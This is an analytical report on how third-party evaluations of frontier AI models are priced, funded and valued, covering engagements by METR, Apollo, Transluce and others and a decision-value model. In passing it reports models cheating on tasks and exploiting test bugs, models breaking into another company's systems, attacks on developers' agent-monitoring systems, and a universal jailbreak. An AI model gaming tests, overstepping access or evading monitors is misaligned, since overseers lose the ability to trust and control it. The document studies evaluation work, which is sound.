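# Pricing and markets for third-party evaluations of AI systems

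## What a developer buys when it pays for an outside evaluation

In a third-party evaluation, an organisation outside the company that developed an AI system tests the system or judges evidence about it. The developer usually wants the result before it releases a new model or while it decides which safeguards the model needs. The evaluator may be a non-profit, a commercial firm or a government institute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among the private evaluators, and the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States among the public ones.

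Developers pay for some outside evaluations but not others. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though some decline it, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, accepts access and free usage from developers but no payment, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Access is often scarcer than money. The same METR document lists fifteen evaluation reports going back to March 2023. Twelve came from partnerships with developers, and the other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, Chinese systems whose weights anyone can download.

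### Running a test and judging evidence

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as finding a flaw in software or planning a laboratory procedure. A safety evaluation tests how the model behaves, for instance whether it deceives its users, or how well its safeguards hold against someone trying to get around them. Capability testers often want a version of the model that never refuses, because a refusal reveals little about whether the model could have done the dangerous thing, but a test of safeguards needs the refusals in place.

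Evaluation techniques differ a good deal in cost. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (AI Security Institute, 2024) describes automated question sets, tasks in which the model acts as an agent with software tools, red-teaming (human experts trying to draw out harmful behaviour), and studies of how much better people perform a task with the model than without it. The institute expected a light automated round to take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and the most intensive work to take several weeks.

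An evaluator can also be useful without running any tests. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes "fact generation" (producing new observations about a model) from "evidence analysis" (assessing what the available facts imply about risk). He finds it odd that writers on auditing so often merge the two, since they require different skills. He suspects that when risks become serious, the developer will supply most of the relevant facts and outsiders only a few.

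METR's reviews of documents by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, are evidence analysis. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Two months later it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very low catastrophic risk through the automation of research. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the risk may still be low. In both engagements METR reviewed two versions of the document or its expected changes, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public text, so part of what a developer gets from such a review is a chance to correct its reasoning.

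*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists three functions of outside evaluation: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. For confirmation, the evaluator checks the developer's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or tracing its reasoning from results to conclusions. For robustness, the evaluator uses its own methods, including simulated attacks. For supplementation, the developer brings in experts it does not employ, such as virologists or security specialists.

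Repeating a test requires a nearly identical model and the exact prompts, which developers may be unwilling or unable to share. A review of methods will not catch mistakes in running the test, and a review of the reasoning relies on documents, which describe how safeguards are designed rather than how they operate. Still, the cheaper methods review is sometimes the right choice. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it through further training. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise the method instead, and changed the final procedure in response.

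### One engagement from start to finish

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 was unpaid, but it passed through the stages of a paid commission.

Scope came first. METR's evaluation covered catastrophic loss of human control over AI, both from GPT-5 itself and from modest further development of it. METR listed the exclusions in its report: the model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its makers intend), misuse, help with biological or nuclear weapons, persuasion and effects on society. Scoping has become more delicate since then. After incidents in outside cybersecurity tests in 2026, OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees scope with evaluators, including requests for internet access or weaker safeguards and expectations about isolating the test environment.

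METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before release. An automated review of the model's written reasoning suggested that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and found many cases of it cheating on the tasks. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about matters METR could not observe. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), those answers made it more confident that the measurements were not misleading.

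On August 1, METR gave OpenAI an interim report. Review and redaction followed. Lucas Sato of METR says the public version omits details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about the interim report, and that none of these cuts affected the conclusions or tone. The decision to release the model was OpenAI's. The company released it on August 7, and METR published its report the same day.

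OpenAI's contracts give it more power over publication than its conduct here would suggest. In the excerpts that OpenAI has published, the evaluator must submit any publication for written approval, and work produced with an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information. When METR evaluated a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, the two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But METR (2026) said that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

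### How much the product varies

An outside evaluation can mean anything from two weeks of queries to years of on-site work. Brundage and colleagues tried to grade this range with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. They use "audit" to mean an outside examination that checks a developer's claims and practices against standards, with deep access to non-public information. The cost figures are also theirs, and they say the uncertainty is very high.

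| Level | Typical length | Access | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with a little internal information | Intentional concealment; abilities that take skill to draw out | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial view inside key systems, internal safety documents, staff interviews | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
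| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An audit's level describes how far to trust its findings, whether good or bad. An AAL-2 audit could establish with moderate confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor. At AAL-1 the auditor largely accepts the developer's statements, and a typical conclusion is that three weeks of queries turned up no evidence of some dangerous ability. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests and checks that the model being examined is the one customers use. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice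 at AAL-1. They recommended that level as a minimum and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They also require that someone other than the developer pay for an AAL-3 audit, so a developer cannot strictly buy one.

Real engagements do not always fit one row. Since early 2026 a few have used embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first. In March one METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the second, METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which its models had broken into another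 company's systems, but the evaluators could not query the model involved. Both engagements went deeper than AAL-1 in one respect but were short and narrow. A buyer comparing two quotes would therefore do better to ask about time, access and scope separately than to rely on a single grade.

### Who else has an interest in the result

The developer may use a result to fix a fault, to decide on release or to reassure others. The evaluator has a reputation to protect, but it usually also wants to be invited back, which is one source of conflicts of interest when the developer pays. The result may also matter to people who had no part in the contract.

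Business customers and government agencies would rather rely on a shared assessment than test every model themselves. Insurers need standardised data to price cover for AI-related harm, and investors have a similar need. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude such harm from their policies. Regulators want to know whether a developer has met its obligations, and the public bears much of the risk if it has not. Governments also make the commercial case for outside evaluation. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption. The network's ten members include the United States, Japan and the European Union.

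These parties do not all want the same product. Someone choosing between models wants results that are comparable across developers, but Shlegeris points out that comparability can make developers less willing to share information, because looking bad then does them more harm. The parties' interests differ most when a result is adverse, meaning that it counts against releasing or continuing to use the model. Such a result may be the most valuable one an evaluation can produce for the public, but it can mean delay, extra work and lost sales for the developer, though it can also help the developer avoid an accident.

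### Why the result is an unusual good

An evaluation takes weeks of specialist labour and a good deal of computing time, but another copy of the report costs almost nothing. The same report could serve the developer, its customers and its insurer if the contract allows it. The terms that OpenAI published bar the evaluator from commercial use of its research findings and restrict disclosure, so the developer buys both the result and control over who else may learn it.

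The quality of an evaluation is hard to judge, even after it is finished. METR's headline measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a human would need for tasks that a model is predicted to complete half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited bugs in the test or broke a task's rules. It was about 11 hours if those runs counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours if they were left out, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement, and it relied partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

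The evaluator's budget also affects the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British cybersecurity test in which raising the model's allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text it processes, improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A cheap evaluation can thus make a model look weaker, and so safer, than it is. If the model causes no harm after release, that doesn't prove the evaluation was sound, because the developer may have been lucky. This makes an evaluation what economists call a credence good, something whose quality the buyer cannot assess even after using it, like car repairs or medical treatment.

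The value of a result depends on whether it could change the developer's decision. A developer that will release the model regardless gains little from an evaluation except, perhaps, a document to show to others. If the model is close to a threshold at which the developer would add safeguards or withhold the model, the same test could be worth many times its cost. Results also lose value as developers change their systems, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. A buyer has to judge a result's value before seeing it, since a buyer who had already seen it would no longer need to pay.

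An ordinary market price gives little guidance here, which leaves three questions. The first is how developers and evaluators set the price, and how else they could set it. The second is whether any price can track decision value, the expected gain from deciding with the result rather than without it, when that gain may be small for the developer and large for everyone else. The third is how the law limits what a developer can do with a result. A developer with a legal duty to undergo an audit, keep records or disclose what it learns is no longer free to ignore an unwelcome result, and may not be allowed to discard it.

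## What evaluations cost and how developers pay for them now

Developers and evaluators rarely publish their contract prices. Most public figures are instead researchers' estimates, grants to evaluators or investment plans. Brundage and colleagues give the most useful estimates, which cover their four levels of audit. An evaluator has to pay for expert labour, computing, building tests, secure access to the model, and liability. Labour costs grow with the length of an engagement, but a test costs the same to build whether the evaluator uses it once or twenty times.

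### Expert labour and computing

Staffing for recent engagements ranges from one person to six. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that the first embedded engagement, at Anthropic, took one person and the investigation of the OpenAI incident took three. METR's *Updates* describe a newer exercise in which one person from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports that a team of six from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months.

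| Engagement | People | Length | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, attack on Anthropic's monitoring (published March 2026) | 1 | 3 weeks | 15 |
| METR and Redwood, investigation of the OpenAI incident | 3 | 6 days | 18 |
| METR and Redwood, attack on OpenAI's monitoring (published October 2026) | 2 | 3 weeks | 30 |
| Apollo Research, assessment at OpenAI (agreed November 2026) | 6 | 4 months | about 520 |

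The last column assumes full-time work and, for the longer engagements, a five-day week. For every $100,000 a year that an employer spends on a specialist's pay, benefits and overheads, the Apollo assignment costs about $200,000 and the October exercise about $12,000. Neither figure includes the weeks spent agreeing the scope or going through a draft with the developer. The developer's own staff also spend time on an evaluation that would not show up in any fee. OpenAI, for example, has promised Apollo access to researchers who can explain the training records.

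Computing costs depend on how many times the evaluator runs each task and how long the model may work on it. Suppose a model costs $5 per million tokens and an evaluator runs 100 tasks ten times each. If the model may use 10 million tokens per attempt, the bill is at most $50,000. If it may use 100 million, the larger allowance in the British cybersecurity test described earlier, the bill could reach $500,000, about as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate for a whole limited audit. An evaluator on a fixed budget therefore has to test fewer abilities if it wants to test each one thoroughly.

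Some evaluators publish the grants that pay for their computing. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that builds and runs benchmarks, lists its larger donations in *Funders*. They include $600,000 for computing from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in July 2026, and $22.7 million in general support from the same donor three months later. Epoch does more than test models, so these sums are a better guide to the organisation's size than to the cost of any one evaluation.

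### Tests, secure access and liability

Before an evaluator can test a model, someone has to invent the task, build the software environment for it, and check that the score reflects the ability being tested. In December 2023 METR offered bounties for task ideas, detailed specifications, and well-tested implementations. Its time-horizon measure also requires an estimate of how long each task takes a person, which adds more skilled labour before any model is tested.

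Developers sometimes pay separately for the creation of benchmarks. In 2024, Anthropic announced that it would fund outside organisations to create benchmarks for advanced capabilities, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI*. Philanthropy also pays for some of this work. Epoch AI lists a $70,000 grant in March 2025 for FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics problems.

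An evaluator can spread the cost of building a test over every model it examines with it. A test that costs $200,000 to build adds $20,000 to the cost of each evaluation if it lasts for ten, but $100,000 if it lasts for only two. Tests stop being useful when models can solve everything in them or when the questions leak into training data. Faster progress in AI therefore raises the cost of an evaluation, even if salaries and token prices stay the same.

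Secure access is costly because an evaluator may hold credentials for unreleased models, or documents that would interest competitors and criminals. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly reachable systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A non-profit that wants access to a developer's most advanced models needs enough security staff to protect that access all year, not only during an engagement.

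Embedded work moves part of this expense to the developer. Anthropic has supplied six METR employees with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* likewise provides for a secure on-site environment. This arrangement keeps sensitive material on the developer's machines but limits the evaluator to the tools the developer allows there.

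Liability is the hardest cost to predict. An evaluator might leak a trade secret, damage an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test, or certify safeguards that later fail. Damage to outside systems is a plausible risk, since models under test reached real systems in incidents in 2026. An evaluator can insure against these risks, negotiate a cap on what it would owe, or bear them itself. A small non-profit could not pay for serious damage out of its reserves, so without insurance the loss may fall on the developer or the victim.

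### What extra access, data and computing buy

An evaluator with a larger budget can buy more staff, queries and computing, but can get deeper access only if the developer agrees. Goyal and colleagues therefore examined how far one resource can make up for a shortage of another.

They simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network that takes in what an auditor could observe and produces a judgement, such as whether a model's reply is a lie. They then varied three resources:

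- **Access**, written ℓ, runs from the model's output alone, through the numerical scores behind that output, to the activity in its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its computation).
- **Data**, written *n*, is the number of queries the auditor can put to the model.
- **Compute**, written *p*, is the number of adjustable parameters in the probe. It measures the capacity of the auditor's analysis and does not include the cost of running the model under test.

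For each combination, the researchers trained probes of several designs, tested them on cases not used in training, and kept the best score, *P*(ℓ, *n*, *p*). Combinations with equal scores form a level curve. If one curve includes both deep access with few queries and shallow access with many queries, an auditor can trade access for data without losing quality. An evaluator that also knew the price of each resource could pick the cheapest point on the curve.

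The results differed by task. The first task was to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. Data and compute improved the estimates more than access did.

Access was decisive, however, for detecting manipulation, where the probe had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or substituted its response to some other input. The early hidden layers, those nearest the input, helped most. An evaluator that suspects a developer of supplying false evidence therefore cannot rely on a bigger query budget and has to ask that developer for access.

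The lie detection experiments used four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Giving the auditor access to one hidden layer was crucial, but access to further layers was not, and more data and compute helped modestly. On kinds of lies that were absent from the probe's training data, more compute still helped, but deeper access did not always help.

This is good evidence that the right budget depends on the question, but it is not yet a guide to prices. The fairness task used classifiers with only five input features, and the largest probe in any task had 200,000 parameters. The researchers also knew the correct answers in advance, which a real auditor does not, and a better method might achieve more with the same resources. Most importantly, a human team looking for an unknown fault works quite differently from a probe trained to recognise a known one. In an earlier experiment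 that Goyal and colleagues cite, which is closer to that situation, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective that a team limited to ordinary queries did not find.

### Who supplies the money

Developers themselves run most of the evaluations they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, maps the evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's testing and safeguards. Of 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving an average of about two per card from anyone else. The same outside evaluators appear in the cards of several developers, and some receive money from a developer whose models they help evaluate. Their funding is more concentrated in a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources than chance would explain.

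The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. It also counts a quick benchmark run and a study lasting months as one evaluation each. The 68% figure therefore doesn't reliably show how developers divide their spending, but it does show that outside work makes up a small part of the public record.

In the largest announced arrangement, the developer pays the evaluator directly. In September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture, a consultancy, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic will fund this itself, though it said that pooled or government money, neither of which existed yet, would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

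According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. That averages at least $200 million a year for each company, which suggests that both expect a large business. The combined sum is not a fee, because half of it is Accenture's own investment and the capacity could include staff and tools that serve other clients. It therefore can't be used to work out what Accenture charges for an evaluation.

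Stanciuc notes that Accenture is also a major customer of Anthropic, as the largest user of its programming tool, Claude Code. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) required evaluators to be independent, meaning that they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has many other clients, so the fee may matter little to the group. Faculty could depend more heavily on the fee, and Accenture's own use of Claude is some sort of operational tie. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and is in early discussions with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and several other organisations.

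METR is funded mostly by donations, from donors that include foundations, wealthy individuals and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help in assessing loss-of-control risks. METR takes no money from developers and refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. The rule on employees matters because many of them are rich and worried about AI risk, and so are likely donors.

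METR has nonetheless raised a lot of money from donors. In October 2024 it was to receive about $17 million from a $38 million project shared with the research institute RAND, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months. Donors often spread such commitments over several years, so this is not an annual budget. The money is for studying what models can do autonomously, testing monitoring systems, assessing risks and investigating incidents, among other things. Since METR charges developers nothing, its donors are in effect paying for the labour of the six METR employees now working at Anthropic.

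OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded assessors in November 2026, and they do not all stand in the same financial position.

- **Transluce**, a non-profit research laboratory, is taking no money. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work from early December, reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models.
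- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to date. Its policy rules out payment here too.
- **Apollo Research** will assess whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. OpenAI supplies the tools and computing.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

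OpenAI generally offers to compensate its assessors, but it is unclear whether Apollo and Goodfire accepted compensation for this work. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings. He also cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that might later sell itself to the developer it assesses has a financial interest in that developer's good opinion, even if it does the assessment for free.

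### Payment in kind

An evaluator that takes no cash from a developer may still receive valuable resources. METR says it uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs and providing devices, infrastructure and a temporary workspace. Access to early or internal models is worth even more to a researcher. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, along with non-public information about how the companies used them.

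Developers have good reasons to pay this way. Evaluators can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access, and it would be odd to charge a charity list price for the tokens it needs to find a company's mistakes. Free tokens also cost the developer less than they save the evaluator, because the list price normally includes a profit margin. Tokens with a list price of $500,000 would normally cost the developer less than that to provide, but an evaluator that lost them would have to raise the full $500,000 or run fewer tests.

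Payment in kind makes evaluators dependent on developers. A well-funded evaluator could buy its own tokens, and METR has received access and tokens from five companies, so losing one supplier would not end its general research. But no donor can replace access to an internal model, because the developer does not sell it. An evaluator whose staff, methods and reputation depend on seeing unreleased systems has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the few companies that have them, even if those companies pay it nothing. Evidence from paid evaluators on whether such ties change results is discussed later.

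Under the Transluce agreement, OpenAI controls access. It must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In return, Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. The two also plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access on terms not yet settled, so Transluce may be negotiating that access while it is still writing up the pilot.

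## What a result is worth to the developer and to everyone else

What a developer spends on an evaluation, in cash or in tokens, may have little to do with what it gains from the result. Transluce is charging OpenAI nothing for work that could change how the company tests its models. Another developer might pay a million dollars for a report that leads to no changes. Decision analysis, the formal study of choices under uncertainty, offers a way to measure the gain. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, set out the method in *Information Value Theory* (1966), which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*.

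### Howard's definition

Howard defined the value of information as the profit a decision-maker expects with the information minus the profit it expects without it. In symbols, the decision value *V* of a test is

*V* = Σₛ P(*s*) · maxₐ E[*u*(*a*) | *s*] − maxₐ E[*u*(*a*)]

where *s* is a possible result, P(*s*) is the probability of that result before the test, *a* is an action and *u*(*a*) is its payoff. To find the payoff with the test, one takes each result in turn, picks the best action given that result, and averages over the results. The part after the minus sign is the expected payoff of the best action without a test. If the same action is best whatever the result, *V* is zero. It can't be negative, because a buyer can always ignore a result, though this assumes that merely holding the result costs nothing, which may not be true of a developer that has to disclose it.

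Howard reasoned that the most a real test could be worth is what the buyer would pay a clairvoyant to remove the same uncertainty completely. In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much, because the company can then bid just below it. A developer choosing between tests should likewise consider what it could do with each answer, because the subject it knows least about may not be the best one to test.

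The formula measures value in expected money, which suits a buyer that is indifferent to risk. For other buyers, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes an alternative, the buying price, which is the most one should pay for the information.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer would earn $100 million by releasing a model. There is a 10% chance that the model has a serious flaw, which would cost the developer $400 million and other people $2 billion. Holding the model back earns nothing. (All these figures are invented.)

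Without a test, the developer expects $100 million minus 10% of $400 million, or $60 million, so it releases. With a perfect test, it would release only a sound model and expect 90% of $100 million, or $90 million. The perfect test is therefore worth $30 million to the developer.

Now suppose a test catches 80% of flaws but also flags 10% of sound models. The developer releases models that pass and holds back those that the test flags.

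| Model and result | Probability | Action | Developer's payoff | Everyone's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, passes | 0.81 | Release | $100 million | $100 million |
| Sound, false alarm | 0.09 | Hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed, passes | 0.02 | Release | −$300 million | −$2,300 million |
| Flawed, caught | 0.08 | Hold back | 0 | 0 |

With the test, the developer's expected payoff is $81 million minus $6 million, or $75 million, which is $15 million more than without it. If the evaluation costs $500,000 to carry out, any price between $500,000 and $15 million leaves both the developer and the evaluator better off.

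The test is worth something to the developer because a flag would change its decision to release. The developer breaks even on release when the chance of a flaw is 25%. A flag raises the chance from 10% to 47%, well above break-even, and a pass lowers it to about 2%.

A developer that starts out more confident will not pay for the same test. If it puts the chance of a flaw at 2%, a flag raises this only to 14%, so the developer would release anyway and the test is worth nothing to it. A perfect test would still be worth $6 million. With these payoffs, the imperfect test has value only if the developer's initial estimate is between 4% and 60%. Its value peaks at $52.5 million when the estimate is 25% and the developer is indifferent between releasing and holding back. *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information* (Bickel, 2008) discusses earlier proofs that information is worth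 most at such a point of indifference. A developer that is very sure of its own safety work will therefore pay little for an outside check, even if that confidence is unjustified.

Developers can also repair a model instead of shelving it. If this developer could remove any flaw for $50 million, it would repair a flagged model and then release it, and the value of the test would rise from $15 million to $23.5 million. If repairs cost $10 million, the developer would repair every model if it had no test, so the test would add only $300,000. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, prove a general version of this result for companies that monitor AI products already in use. Evaluation has no value if the company would make the same repairs after every finding, for example because it cannot make repairs or has fixed its repair schedule in advance. They conclude that a company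 cannot judge its evaluation budget separately from its repair budget.

### Counting other people's losses

A flawed release costs society $2.3 billion, after subtracting the $100 million that the developer earns. Releasing the model untested therefore gives society an expected loss of $140 million, while using the imperfect test gives it an expected gain of $35 million. The test is worth $175 million to society compared with the untested release that the developer would otherwise choose.

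The gain is only $35 million compared with holding the model back, which would be the best choice for society without a test. A regulator that could forbid the release should value the test at that amount, but a philanthropist who cannot stop the release should value it at $175 million, provided the developer will act on the result. If the developer would release regardless, the test is worth nothing to society either, unless the result reaches someone else who can act.

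The developer would rationally refuse to pay $20 million for a test that spares other people an expected $160 million in losses, because those losses don't appear in its accounts. The calculation leaves out what customers gain from a sound model beyond the price they pay. Every $100 million of such gains would reduce the $175 million by $9 million, because false alarms would deprive customers of a sound model.

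### Liability, insurance and reputation

Liability law can make the developer take other people's losses into account. If the developer had to compensate everyone in full, a flaw would cost it $2.4 billion. It would then hold back an untested model and pay up to $35 million for the imperfect test, the same amount the test is worth to a regulator. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) showed that strict liability, under which the injurer pays even if it took proper care, gives the right incentive to learn about risks. Under negligence rules, which excuse an injurer that took enough care, the incentive depends on the details of the rule.

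More liability raises the price a developer will pay for a test only up to a point. If a flaw would cost the developer $1 billion in total, it would be indifferent between releasing the untested model and holding it back, and would pay up to $63 million for the test. Beyond that point, extra liability makes the developer more cautious but makes the test less valuable to it, because it would hold back the untested model anyway and a pass is less reassuring when a missed flaw costs more. A high price for evaluations is therefore not by itself evidence that the law is working.

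A company with few assets has less to lose. If it could lose only $200 million before going bankrupt, it would release the model even after a flag, so the test would be worthless to it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem (Shavell 2008, *Liability for accidents*). Insurance can have the same effect. A policy that covered half of the developer's $400 million loss, at a premium that didn't depend on test results, would also make the test worthless to the developer.

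Bajtelsmit and Thistle, in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, give another reason why an insured company may prefer not to know how dangerous its activity is. A company that finds out risks bad news and a higher bill, whereas an uninformed company can insure against that uncertainty along with the accident itself. The advantage of staying uninformed can outweigh the benefit of the better precautions that the information would allow, even when the information is free. The argument depends on the company being risk-averse, so it probably applies better to a small developer than to one of the largest. Insurers can restore some of the incentive to find out by charging more at renewal to clients with a record of losses.

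Reputation works much like liability but doesn't require a court. A developer that expects to lose customers after an accident will pay more to avoid one, but only if the public can trace the harm to its model. Tracing it is easier when a chatbot gives dangerous advice than when an anonymous attacker uses a model to write malicious software.

### Results that arrive late or go stale

Information about a risk has value only if it arrives before the decision it bears on, a point Bajtelsmit and Thistle take from the legal economist Louis Kaplow. If a result arrives after the developer has committed to a launch, the developer can still repair or withdraw the system, but some of the harm may already have happened.

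Rushing also makes tests worse. METR tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models in 2025 in what it called a relatively short time and with only simple software tools around the models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that the models would have performed better if it had put in more effort. If a rushed version of the test in the example catches 40% of flaws instead of 80%, its value to the developer falls from $15 million to $3 million. A developer that loses $4 million for each week of delay would therefore wait at most three weeks for the better version. The delay would be worth far more to society, because the rushed test raises the chance of a $2 billion loss to others by 4 percentage points, an expected cost of $80 million.

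Results also become outdated as a system changes. Zhang and Esposito estimated how quickly this happened for one AI agent that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 of its recorded interviews from March to August 2026. The agent's reliability shifted even between the company's recorded updates. At the estimated rate of change, after about five weeks a score was too uncertain to use for detecting even the largest shift seen after an update. They stress that this estimate is imprecise, and it comes from a single product.

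### Marketing and compliance

An evaluation can be worth buying even if it could never change the release decision. Suppose a pass would bring the confident developer, which puts the chance of a flaw at 2%, an extra $20 million from business customers who want reassurance. The developer expects an 88.6% chance of passing, so the test is worth about $17.7 million to it as marketing, provided it can keep a failure secret. Customers may learn something from the result, and if they avoid models without a pass, the test has decision value for them even though it has none for the developer.

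Customers and public agencies can therefore create demand for evaluations that the developer would not buy out of curiosity. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest ones for uses such as health and defence. But the developer may then want the cheapest or most favourable evaluation that its customers will accept. Compliance rules create the same risk. A developer that needs a report to avoid a $10 million penalty will pay up to $10 million for one, but an accurate report is worth no more to it than a careless one that satisfies the rule.

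Alarming results can be good for marketing too. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that findings about dangerous abilities make a developer look good, because a model that could help with a cyberattack must be good at programming. He thinks this encourages evaluators to run dramatic capability tests rather than carefully measure how often a model misbehaves. The incentive is plausible, though a dramatic finding may also be true and useful.

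### Whether results have changed release decisions

When OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, Leicht complained that worrying results had no tangible effect on deployment and that evaluators rarely made recommendations. The record since then is more mixed.

In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had hired it to examine for sabotage (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic released a later version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model also describes a wide range of the company's own tests, so it is hard to know how much Apollo's advice contributed. One commenter in the online discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that Anthropic did not hire Apollo again to test the final model. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* likewise argues that a second outside assessment would have kept most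 of its value, though it also describes the released model as quite unlikely to pose catastrophic risks.

In 2026, the British AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert effort, found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own tests confirmed this, but the institute could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The result evidently had some value because it prompted a repair, but how much depends on whether the repair worked, and the public has only OpenAI's word for that.

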